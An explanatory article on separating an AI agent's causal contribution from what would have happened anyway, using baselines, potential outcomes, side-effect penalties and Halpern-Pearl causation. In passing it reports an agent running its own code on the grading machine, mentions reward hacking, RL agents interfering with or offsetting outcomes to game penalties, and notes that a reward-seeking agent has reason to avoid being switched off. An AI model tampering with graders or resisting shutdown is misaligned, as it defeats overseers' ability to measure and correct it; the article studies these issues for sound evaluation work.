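# Separating an AI agent's contribution from what would have happened anyway

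## Why a successful outcome does not show that the agent produced it

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing each action based on what has happened so far. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts, memory and retries. Evaluators usually judge an agent by the state of things at the end of a run, such as whether a service is back up or a customer has the right booking. This check establishes that the desired outcome is present, but not whether it would have been present without the agent. That is a causal question, and statisticians worked out how to ask such questions about crops and medicines long before AI agents existed.

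### Basic terms

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) models an agent and its environment as two systems that take turns exchanging signals. The environment supplies an observation, the agent updates its memory and responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including other people. The environment's next state depends on both the agent's last action and the environment's previous state. The second dependence means that a successful outcome doesn't show that the agent produced it, since servers restart themselves and customers change their minds whether or not an agent is at work.

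The outcome is whatever feature of the final state the evaluator cares about. The gross score is the share of runs (or the amount of value) in which the desired outcome is present at the end, regardless of what caused it. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a framework for building benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, defines a set of acceptable final states for each task. A run succeeds when its final state is in that set, "indicating that the agent has produced the required persistent changes". That inference holds only if the environment could not have reached the set without the agent. Benchmarks for repairing live computer services have often worked the same way. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier benchmark that passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and another that passes it when the alert clears.

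To test the inference an evaluator needs a baseline, an alternative course of events to set beside the agent's result. The net effect is then

$$\text{net effect} = \text{gross score} - \text{score under the baseline}.$$

The simplest baseline is a run in which nobody acts. Evaluators can also use a random agent, a simple rule or a person as the baseline, and the net effect depends on which one they choose.

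### One hundred faults

Suppose a company's monitoring system reports 100 service faults in a month. Left alone, 60 of them clear within an hour, because a retry gets through or a spike in traffic passes. The company puts an agent on the job, and with the agent at work 75 are clear after an hour. The gross score is 75%. The net effect is 75 − 60, or 15 points. Since the best attainable score is 100%, the room for improvement (best score minus baseline) is 40 points, and the agent's share of it is

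$$\frac{\text{gross} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{75-60}{100-60} = \frac{15}{40} = 37.5\%.$$

The share of the possible gain is useful for comparing results with different baselines. An agent that raises a score from 90 to 95 out of 100 gains only 5 points, but that is half of the possible gain. The share is unreliable when the baseline is close to the ceiling, because a single chance result can change it a lot. If 98 of the 100 faults cleared unaided, one more fault cleared by luck would move the share by 50 percentage points.

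### Two results, one of them unseen

The 60 in the example can't be observed, because with the agent on duty, nobody sees what would have happened to the same 100 faults without it. Statisticians describe this problem by giving each case two potential outcomes. For fault $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the result with the agent and $Y_i(0)$ the result without it, each equal to 1 if the fault is clear after an hour and 0 if not. The agent's effect on that fault is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe both values for the same case, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The missing value is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to another cause, so "the effect of the agent" has no meaning until someone specifies what would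 have been used instead.

One of two general ways around the problem is to assume that the case would have stayed as it was. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed off, since the room was dark a moment earlier. Holland notes that this confidence would have no basis if the light had already been flicking on and off for no apparent reason. Faults that clear by themselves undermine the assumption in the same way. Software sometimes allows a much stronger version of this approach. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can return a run to an earlier point, hold its random elements fixed and branch from there, so an analyst can play out both versions. An analyst can't do this with a live service that has real customers.

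The other way is to give up on the single case and estimate an average. Because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages,

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],$$

engineers can hand some faults to the agent, leave others alone, and compare the two groups. They have to choose at random. If the engineer on call passes only the stubborn faults to the agent, the others will clear more often for reasons that have nothing to do with it. They also need enough faults. With 100 in each group and observed rates of 75% and 60%, the usual 95% interval for the net effect runs from about 2 points to about 28, which is fair evidence that the agent helps and poor evidence of how much.

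In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) apply the same notation to whole policies. They define the value of a policy, $V(\pi)$, as the expected potential outcome when $\pi$ is in force throughout a run, and the gain as $V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy. Their policies decide when a reviewer should interrupt an agent, and $\pi_0$ never interrupts. For the 100 faults, $\pi$ is the agent and $\pi_0$ is a null policy that takes no action.

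### What the average leaves open

A net effect of 15 points tempts people to conclude that the agent fixed 15 faults and left the rest as they were. It may instead have fixed 25 and caused 10 failures, by interfering with faults that were about to clear:

| | Clear with the agent | Still open with the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would clear without the agent | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Would stay open without the agent | 25 | 15 | 40 |
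| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Only the totals are observable, and they are consistent with many other splits. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derived the tightest limits that such data can place on the share of cases a treatment makes worse. If $p_0$ is the success rate without the treatment and $p_1$ the rate with it, the harmed share lies between $\max(p_0 - p_1, 0)$ and $\min(p_0, 1 - p_1)$. Here, the agent made the outcome worse for between 0 and 25 faults, and so was responsible for fixing between 15 and 40. It therefore caused between a fifth and just over half of its 75 successes. Collecting more faults of the same sort would not narrow this range, because no fault can be observed both with and without the agent.

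Sorting the faults by type narrows the range for how many the agent kept from clearing. Suppose 50 of them are network glitches. All 50 clear unaided, but only 45 clear with the agent at work. The other 50 are configuration errors, of which 10 clear unaided and 30 clear with the agent. The totals are still 60 unaided and 75 with the agent. The agent must have kept exactly 5 glitches and at most 10 configuration errors from clearing, so the range shrinks from 0–25 to 5–15.

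Harm of this kind does occur in practice. Fu and colleagues recorded agents undoing their own correct repairs, including 38 runs in which an agent corrected a limit on database connections and later raised it above the permitted maximum. The pattern is familiar in medicine. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes a cancer treatment that improves survival through its therapeutic effect but injures patients through side effects.

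### Where unearned credit comes from

Sometimes the agent's goal has already been met before it starts. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, built 1,039 tasks in which one model takes over another's unfinished work. In their simulated order service, the first model may already have updated a customer's address, and anyone who checked only the final address would credit the second model with the change. Li and colleagues therefore judge the second model relative to the progress it inherits. They check whether it recognises that the update is complete and avoids repeating it.

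In other tasks, an agent can get the right result by doing nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passes these tasks. That agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on the language model GPT-4o.

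The 100-faults example involves natural recovery, and one study gives some indication of how common that is. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified serious incidents at Microsoft by how they ended. After excluding false alarms, it attributed 19.7% to self-recovery, meaning that a retry mechanism worked or abnormal readings returned to normal. This figure is probably too low to serve as a do-nothing baseline, because engineers worked on the remaining incidents, and some of those might also have cleared if the engineers had waited.

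Other actors also contribute to successful outcomes. A user may rephrase a request until it nearly contains the answer, or an engineer may restart the server while the agent is still reading logs. The scaffold can also do part of the model's work. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that one scaffold will repair or retry a malformed command that another rejects, so the same attempt by the same model can have different results.

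An agent can also succeed by luck. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each agent a probability of success on each task and treats each run as a single draw. An agent with a 30% chance of passing a task will pass it twice in a row about 9% of the time.

An agent tampering with its grader is a separate problem, because the desired outcome never occurs. For example, Fu and colleagues caught an agent running its own code on the grading machine.

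### The agent that seems to have done nothing

The opposite error arises when things would have got worse without the agent. Suppose a second agent looks after 100 healthy services overnight, 20 of which would otherwise have run out of disk space by morning, and 95 are still up. Compared with the evening before, the agent seems to have lost five services. But only 80 would have been up without it, so it saved 15, the same net effect as the agent that clears faults. If all 100 had stayed up, the record would have shown no change, and a manager might have cancelled the agent as a waste of money.

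A before-and-after comparison depends on what Holland calls temporal stability, the assumption that the result without the agent's intervention would be the same whenever it was measured. This assumption fails when a fault clears on its own, which makes the agent look more effective than it was, or when a disk keeps filling up, which makes it look less effective.

### When the difference matters

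A gross score misleads most when it is used for forecasting. Suppose the company moves its fault-clearing agent to a data centre where only 20 faults in 100 clear unaided. It has no reason to expect 75% again, because much of that figure came from the old environment. Assume the agent's success rates stay the same, both for faults that would clear unaided and for those that would not. If it originally fixed 15 faults and harmed none, it will now clear 20 + (15/40 × 80) = 50 faults in 100. If it fixed 25 and harmed 10, the forecast is about 67, and in the extreme case of 40 fixed and 25 harmed, it is about 92. All three forecasts are consistent with the original measurements of 60% cleared without the agent and 75% with it.

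Even when an agent does contribute to a success, it may not do so under different conditions. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the type of floor always matched the side on which the reward lay. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left 99.6% of the time. This fell to 53.6% once the analysts moved the reward independently of the floor, because the agent had been using the floor to choose its direction. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and reward, stayed at 99.6%. Watching the two agents succeed in the original maze would not have revealed this difference.

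The baseline matters less when comparing agents. If two agents face the same faults under the same conditions, the baseline cancels, and the gap between their gross scores equals the gap between their net effects. But an easy source of success can still shrink that gap. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) compared two models whose scores differed by 5.0 points under clean conditions. When the correct answer was available to both, the difference was −0.6 points, which eliminated the lead but was too small to show that the order had reversed.

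A company that pays 10 dollars for every cleared fault spends 750 dollars in the month, or 50 dollars for each additional fault cleared. Of the 25 faults still open at the end, in the split shown in the table, 10 would have cleared if the agent had not acted, and the other 15 would have stayed open anyway. Blaming the agent for all 25 would therefore be as wrong as excusing it entirely. Where two causes were each enough to produce a result, even a full table of potential outcomes would not settle which deserves the credit.

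The gross score is enough for some purposes. A customer who needs a working service at nine o'clock doesn't need to know who restored it. A buyer choosing between complete systems for the same job can compare their total scores, as long as nobody then credits the difference to the language model inside, as Zhu and colleagues argue. The gross score also equals the net effect when the baseline is zero, and evaluators can design tasks to make it zero. Fu and colleagues included a repair task in their benchmark only if the fault persisted in a trial run where nobody acted. Their best system's score of 64.3% is therefore, as far as those trials can establish, a net effect over doing nothing. Among the twelve other benchmarks they compared, they found none that reported checking both that a correct fix passes and that doing nothing fails.

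## Theory: which alternative the agent should be compared with

Fu and colleagues had a clear baseline because they checked their repair tasks with a trial run in which nobody acted. An evaluator can create this kind of baseline by leaving the agent uninstalled, by installing it and keeping it idle, or by letting it work for a while and then stopping it. The choice can change the net effect calculated for the same run.

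### Seven baselines for one server

Suppose a company rates the health of a server from 0 to 10. The server starts a six-hour shift at 10 and loses a point an hour if nobody attends to it, so it would end at 4. Instead, an agent manages the server for the shift. The agent's memory use immediately lowers the rating by one point, but the agent prevents any further decline, so the shift ends at 9. A program issuing permitted commands at random would have left the server at 2.

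The agent scores −1 against the starting state, +5 against a server with no agent, and +7 against random commands. All three figures are correct. The table adds four more comparisons, including one with a script that restarts the server every hour and one with a technician.

| Baseline | Question | Server ends at | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Is the server better or worse than before the shift? | 10 | −1 |
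| No agent deployed | What did deploying the agent change? | 4 | +5 |
| Agent present but idle | What did the agent's actions change, once it was installed? | 3 | +6 |
| Stepwise inaction (idle in the last hour only) | What did the latest action change? | 8 | +1 |
| Random action | Did it matter which actions the agent chose? | 2 | +7 |
| Reference policy (hourly restart) | Is the agent better than this named alternative? | 7 | +2 |
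| Replacement (a technician covers the shift) | What would the company have had instead? | 9.5 | −0.5 |

### Penalties for side effects

Most of these baselines come from research on side effects, the damage an agent does because nobody thought to forbid it. The usual example is a robot that carries a box across a room and breaks a vase on the way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A designer could deduct reward for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot shouldn't break. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) therefore proposed penalising an agent for any change it makes to the world, compared with a world in which nobody had managed to turn it on.

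Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two separate choices. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, write the main candidates for $s'$ in terms of $T_\varnothing$, one step of the environment with an idle agent. The initial-state baseline is always $s_0$. The initial-inaction baseline at time $t$ is $T_\varnothing^t(s_0)$, the starting state after $t$ idle steps. The future-inaction baseline applies $T_\varnothing$ to the state the agent has reached by now.

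An evaluator makes the same comparison but counts the difference as credit instead of a penalty, so only some of the failures described in the side-effects literature carry over to evaluation.

### Two failures on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt adds no steps. With the initial state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent is penalised for it. Under two of the three distance measures, agents learned to take the dish off the belt. This is called interference, because the agent stops a change that would have happened without it. On a scale where 0 means taking the sushi and 1 is the best possible behaviour, these agents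 scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either kind of inaction as the baseline, agents scored close to 1, because the diner also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later isolated the baseline's effect on interference. An agent has an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effect term left, some other policy earns more than the baseline policy. The side-effect term in these experiments rewarded agents for keeping future tasks possible, and some of those tasks become impossible once someone eats the sushi. The agent interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with an inaction baseline. In a version that used a neural network to approximate the calculation, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.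 The number of side effects in the other test environments was the same with and without the baseline.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found a similar problem on a larger scale in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used SafeLife, a game from Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. One group of agents was penalised for every cell that differed from its initial value. In levels where the patterns stayed still, these agents did little damage but earned less reward than others. In levels with a source of random new cells, they wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. On those levels, agents trained with Turner and colleagues' own method earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. The two methods use different distance measures as well as different baselines,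 so the baseline may not explain the whole gap, although the first group's reward did collapse in the levels where the environment changed by itself.

An evaluator who compares before and after makes the mistake behind interference.

The other failure appears when the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the idle run, so an agent penalised for differing from that run keeps incurring the penalty for as long as the vase is whole. Under several of the distance measures, Krakovna and colleagues found what they call offsetting, in which agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

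The comparison with the idle run correctly shows that the vase is whole because of the agent. Offsetting arises when a designer penalizes the agent for that difference. An evaluator who treats the difference as credit would credit the agent with one saved vase, and would withdraw the credit if the agent put the vase back on the belt. The agent would score zero for saving the vase if the evaluator compared the outcome with the initial state instead.

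### Inaction one step at a time

Stepwise inaction was meant to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, idling leaves it off, so the agent incurs no further penalty. Every penalty with this baseline performed well on the vase task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also adopts it, on the grounds that it doesn't penalize idling or penalize the same action repeatedly.

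Comparing outcomes immediately after an action misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole a moment later. A comparison made when the vase lands misses the effect too, because by then it would have broken even if the agent had idled. Researchers therefore run the idle policy forward from both the state after the action and the state after idling, and compare the results. They call this procedure an inaction rollout.

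If an evaluator lets these rollouts continue to the end of the run, the stepwise effects add up. Let $J_t$ be the expected final value when the agent follows its own policy for $t$ steps and idles for the rest of a run of $T$ steps. The effect of step $t$ is $J_t - J_{t-1}$, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_t - J_{t-1}) = J_T - J_0,$$

which is the net effect over an agent that idles throughout. On the server, six hourly effects of 1 point make 6.

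Even when the agent's total effect is measured correctly, the share credited to each action can be useless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where idling at any moment means a crash. Both rollouts end in a crash whether or not the agent has just turned the wheel, so almost every turn has an effect of zero. The final manoeuvre, which brings the car safely to a stop, gets the credit for the whole journey. Krakovna and colleagues were worried instead that an agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because both rollouts would end in a crash anyway.

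The sum also works only if gains count as well as losses. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the vase against the agent when it opens the door but gives no credit when it closes the door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. An evaluator who counted both gains and losses would correctly record a loss of one vase on opening and a gain of one on closing. Krakovna and colleagues instead recommended running the idle policy from the start of the episode, although Krakovna's group had favoured the stepwise version two years earlier.

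Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that neither inaction from the start nor stepwise inaction is a good enough baseline for a penalty. Closing the door is desirable because it undoes something that was only a means to the task, whereas putting the vase back on the belt undoes the point of the task. Comparison with inaction from the start encourages both actions, and comparison with stepwise inaction encourages neither. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has a reason to leave the vase alone. Lindner and colleagues objected that some tasks have no finished state, that a large enough reward could lead the agent to ignore other damage, and that an agent still collecting reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

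Lindner and colleagues also disagree with Krakovna's group about what a baseline is for. They want it to represent safe conduct, and doing nothing at the wheel on a motorway is plainly unsafe. In the 2020 paper, the baseline represents whatever happens by default, however bad, because it is meant to filter out results that the agent didn't cause. The default is the better choice for assigning credit. An agent that keeps a car on the road has prevented a crash if the driver's seat would otherwise have been empty, but usually the company would have hired a driver.

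### An absent agent and an idle one

Many papers treat an agent that does nothing as equivalent to no agent. Krakovna and colleagues assume an idle action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This equivalence can fail even in a simple game like SafeLife, where the agent freezes the cells next to it, so that they neither come to life nor die. An idle agent can therefore disturb a pattern just by standing near it. The server agent also affects the outcome just by being present, because it uses memory. Its actions added 6 points and its presence subtracted 1, for a total of +5.

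Comparing each agent with its own idle version can therefore make a bad agent look better than it is. Suppose installing a second agent takes 3 points off the server, and the agent then prevents all further decline. The server ends at 7. If this agent had sat idle, the server would have ended at 1, so the agent scores +6. The first agent gets the same score, even though it leaves the server 2 points better off than the second does. Compared with a server that has no agent, the first agent scores +5 and the second scores +3.

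The agent's absence can also have its own effects, because people respond to it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal to start the agent travels down a wire through unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the set of worlds in which the signal fails. But they point out that designers whose machine failed to start would probably try again and might begin to doubt their own estimates, so those worlds would differ in the designers' behaviour as well as in the agent's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the machine in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running, much as drug trials use a dummy pill so that patients can't tell whether they are getting the drug. Any visible difference would then come from the machine's decisions and not from people's knowledge that it exists.

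Another difficulty is that an environment with random elements can turn out differently each time the agent does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore sample 1,000 successive states from a run without the agent's actions and 1,000 from the end of the agent's run, and compare the average patterns. Even with 1,000 samples, the measured distance between two idle runs is about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. An evaluator who compared an agent's run with just one idle run could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the agent.

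Armstrong and Levinstein describe a more extreme case. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because of the apricots in it. Alice wins by that one vote, so in this single history the breakfast decided the election. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that its impact should still count as low, because nobody could have predicted the result and many other small things could have swung such a close vote. They compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, which amounts to averaging over luck.

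A different approach is to hold random events fixed when comparing actions. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents with a model that uses what was observed in a run to predict what other actions would have led to under the same random events. They subtract the predicted result as a baseline, and prove conditions under which this makes the learning signal less noisy without biasing it. The baseline is still a prediction, but such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one when the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the changes the agent makes, because it can use observations of the environment's changes instead of having to forecast them.

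### A separate entry for the agent's absence

Reinforcement-learning theory usually describes an environment by its transition probabilities. For each action $a$, a matrix $P_a$ gives the probability of moving from any state $s$ to any state $s'$ when the agent takes that action. This framework can describe an environment without the agent only by treating the agent's absence as one of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues note that even this is difficult in environments with no do-nothing action.

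Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add one more matrix, $P_\varnothing$, which describes how the environment changes when nobody deploys the agent. Starting from the state at the time when the agent becomes available, this matrix generates a baseline trajectory $S_0, S_1^\varnothing, S_2^\varnothing, \ldots$ The baseline value is the expected total reward along it,

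$$V^\varnothing = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(S_{t+1}^\varnothing)\right],$$

where $r$ represents what the designer wants and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Performance above $V^\varnothing$ is beneficial and performance below it is detrimental. Theorists more often measure an agent's distance from the best possible policy, which can't separate a harmful agent from one that merely helps less than it could.

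The example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one location that people want to reach and another that they want to avoid. Past human effort has brought the state near the good location. Without the agent, people continue this effort, and at each step the state stays put with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves one square closer to the good location. The baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this is the value of staying in the starting state forever, and about 3.7 comes from people's further improvements.

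An agent that achieved 7.0 in this world would leave the designer 0.8 worse off than having no agent, even though its score is positive and well above the 4.1 that a frozen starting state would yield. Judging how large this harm is requires a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the grid it is exactly 0. Marklund and colleagues call performance $\eta$-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction $\eta$ of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value. Here the agent has fallen 0.8/7.8, or about a tenth of the way.

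The formalism requires evaluators to specify what would happen without the agent, including what people would do, but it doesn't tell them what that is. In the grid, Marklund and colleagues chose $P_\varnothing$ themselves. A company has to estimate it, which involves the same difficulties as estimating any other counterfactual.

### Random action as a zero point

Evaluators of game-playing agents often use a scale on which 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is a person's score. Marklund and colleagues argue that random action can't stand in for the agent's absence, because its effect varies so much between environments. In the building game Minecraft, an agent pressing random keys would change almost nothing, so it would score only slightly below baseline value. In an environment where random actions are likely to do serious damage, it could score near orthogonal value. Zero would then mean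 "nothing happened" in one environment and "everything is ruined" in the other, so averaging scores across the two would mix different quantities.

Random commands leave the server in a worse state, scoring 2, than doing nothing, which scores 4. If scores are rescaled so that the random result is 0 and a perfect 10 is 1, the agent's 9 becomes (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or about 0.88, but doing nothing still scores (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. The random result also depends on which commands are permitted. If the developers added a command that deletes files, the random result would drop and every other agent's rescaled score would rise, even though no agent had improved.

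A random policy is still useful for checking whether an agent's choices matter. If random commands had left the server at 8, most of what looked like skill would not have depended on which commands the agent chose.

### Named alternatives and replacements

A reference policy is more informative when someone would use it. The agent beats the hourly restart by 2 points, which matters to a company that already has the restart script. But the analyst can choose any reference policy, and the meaning of a negative score depends on that choice. Marklund and colleagues make this point about reward hacking, where an agent games its stated objective. The definition they discuss compares the agent with a reference policy chosen by the analyst. If that policy is good, an agent can do worse than it and still do more good than harm.

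The replacement baseline removes some of this freedom by comparing the agent with whoever would otherwise have done the work. Marklund and colleagues mention a version that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post, for agents that can pass any decision to a human. It compares the agent with one that passes every decision to the human. In the server example, the technician would have finished the shift at 9.5, so the agent's score is −0.5. A company with a technician available loses half a point of server health by using the agent, but gets back six hours of the technician's time. With the same agent and server, a company with nobody to spare gains 5 points.

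"No agent" is an incomplete description of the alternative unless it specifies what people would do without the agent. If a company would have called a technician, then deploying no agent and using the technician are the same alternative. Randomised trials that give an AI system to only some workers account for this, because the other workers still do the job in their own way.

### When the baseline changes a ranking

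Subtracting the same baseline from two agents' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, but dividing each task's gain by the room for improvement on that task can reverse which agent ranks higher overall. For example, if a policy that does nothing scores 90 on task A and 0 on task B, and the best attainable score on each is 100, then a 10-point gain is all of the possible improvement on A but only a tenth of it on B.

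| | Task A | Task B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X, gross score | 98 | 40 | 69 |
| Agent Y, gross score | 91 | 50 | 70.5 |
| Agent X, net effect | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| Agent Y, net effect | 1 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Agent X, share of possible gain | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Agent Y, share of possible gain | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Y leads by 1.5 points on the gross score and by the same 1.5 points after subtraction. On the share of the possible gain, X leads by 0.60 to 0.30. To see why, write $x_k$ and $y_k$ for the two agents' scores on task $k$, $b_k$ for the baseline and $c_k$ for the ceiling. The difference between their shares on that task is

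$$\frac{x_k - b_k}{c_k - b_k} - \frac{y_k - b_k}{c_k - b_k} = \frac{x_k - y_k}{c_k - b_k}.$$

The baseline cancels out of the numerator but remains in the denominator, where it acts as a weight. A point on task A counts ten times as much as a point on task B, because task A has only 10 points to gain and task B has 100. X's 7-point lead on task A is therefore worth 0.70, while Y's 10-point lead on task B is worth 0.10.

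The ranking therefore depends on which baseline the evaluator uses. With everything else unchanged, X leads whenever task A's baseline is above 30, and Y leads whenever it is below. Doing nothing scores 90 on task A. If a random policy scored 20, an evaluator who used it as the baseline would put Y narrowly ahead, by 0.694 to 0.688, while one who used inaction would put X far ahead on the same runs.

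The right average depends on the purpose. If a point is worth the same amount of money on both tasks, the company should prefer Y. If the aim is to find which agent captures more of the possible gain, X is ahead, but its lead comes entirely from task A, where the high baseline magnifies the effect of chance.

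## Theory: dividing credit when several causes were each enough

Even with a sensible baseline, subtraction can give an agent no credit for work it plainly did when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose a company's server crashes twice. The first time, two agents send a restart command at the same moment, and either command would have been enough. The second time, one agent restarts the server at 2:00, five minutes before an automatic backup would have done so. Philosophers call the first case overdetermination and the second preemption.

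Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Under this test, the two agents that sent simultaneous commands each get zero credit, because either command would have restarted the server without the other. Yet the server would have stayed down if neither agent had acted. The agent that acted at 2:00 also gets zero credit, because the backup would have had the server running by 2:05.

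Describing the outcome more precisely sometimes helps. If the company asks why the server was running at 2:03, the agent passes the test and gets credit for five minutes of service. That answer may be enough for a company that loses money by the minute. But a more precise description doesn't distinguish between the two simultaneous commands, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know which component brought the server back.

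### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it to altered versions of the situation, which they call contingencies. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of their definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. All three start with a model, which consists of variables and a rule for each one. For the two agents, let $A$ and $B$ equal 1 if the agent sends its command, and let $S$ equal 1 if the server restarts. The rule is $S = \max(A, B)$. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

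1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted contingency, the outcome would not have happened without the event.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. (Otherwise "sending the command and writing a log entry" would count as a cause.)

The original version permits contingencies in which other variables take values they didn't actually have. If $B$ is set to 0, the server restarts when $A$ is 1 and stays down when $A$ is 0, so the first agent's command is a cause. The same argument makes the second agent's command a cause. The 2015 version only lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values. With $B$ held at 1, the server restarts whatever the first agent does, and the same is true with the agents swapped, so neither command is a cause alone. Together they are a cause, and each is part of it. If the server had needed both commands,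 each would have passed the ordinary but-for test and been a cause in its own right. Only the 2015 version therefore distinguishes "either was enough" from "both were needed".

For the second crash, let $K$ equal 1 if the backup is scheduled. The rule $S = \max(A, K)$ has the same form as before, so this model can't show which component did the work. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to add variables for how the result came about. Let $R_A$ equal 1 if the agent's command brings the server up, and $R_K$ equal 1 if the backup does. Then

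$$R_A = A, \qquad R_K = 1 \text{ only if } K = 1 \text{ and } R_A = 0, \qquad S = \max(R_A, R_K).$$

The backup never ran, so $R_K$ was 0. If the analyst holds $R_K$ at 0 and removes the agent's command, the server stays down, so the agent is a cause. Removing the backup does not change the outcome, whichever variables the analyst holds at their actual values, so the backup is not a cause.

The original version also concludes that the backup is not a cause, but it needs an extra requirement to do so. If the agent had not acted, the server would have depended on the backup, which suggests that the backup is a cause too. The original version therefore also requires a cause to be enough to produce the outcome when the analyst returns intermediate variables to their actual values. In this case, with $R_K$ back at 0, the server stays down even though the backup is scheduled, so the backup does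 not meet the requirement.

The verdict on the second crash depended on adding two variables to the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another, and considers this an advantage because the disagreement becomes one about which model describes the world better. Engineers can often settle that disagreement for a server by reading the restart log. It is harder to settle when the components are people or language models that influenced each other in conversation.

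The but-for test does better when an action both prompts a threat and averts it. In an example Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the person would die if the poison were held fixed and the antidote removed. The but-for test gives the bodyguard no credit, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. The same applies to an agent that sets off a fault and then repairs it. Halpern avoids crediting such causes by excluding contingencies less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin poisoning coffee that has no antidote in it. That requires judging what is normal, whereas comparing the run with one that had no agent gives the right answer directly.

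### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is a yes-or-no matter. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a degree. If $k$ is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

or 0 if the event is not a cause at all. With two simultaneous restart commands, one change is needed (removing the other command), so each agent has degree 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has degree 1. These degrees don't have to add up to 1. The six winning voters at 6–5 have a total of 6.

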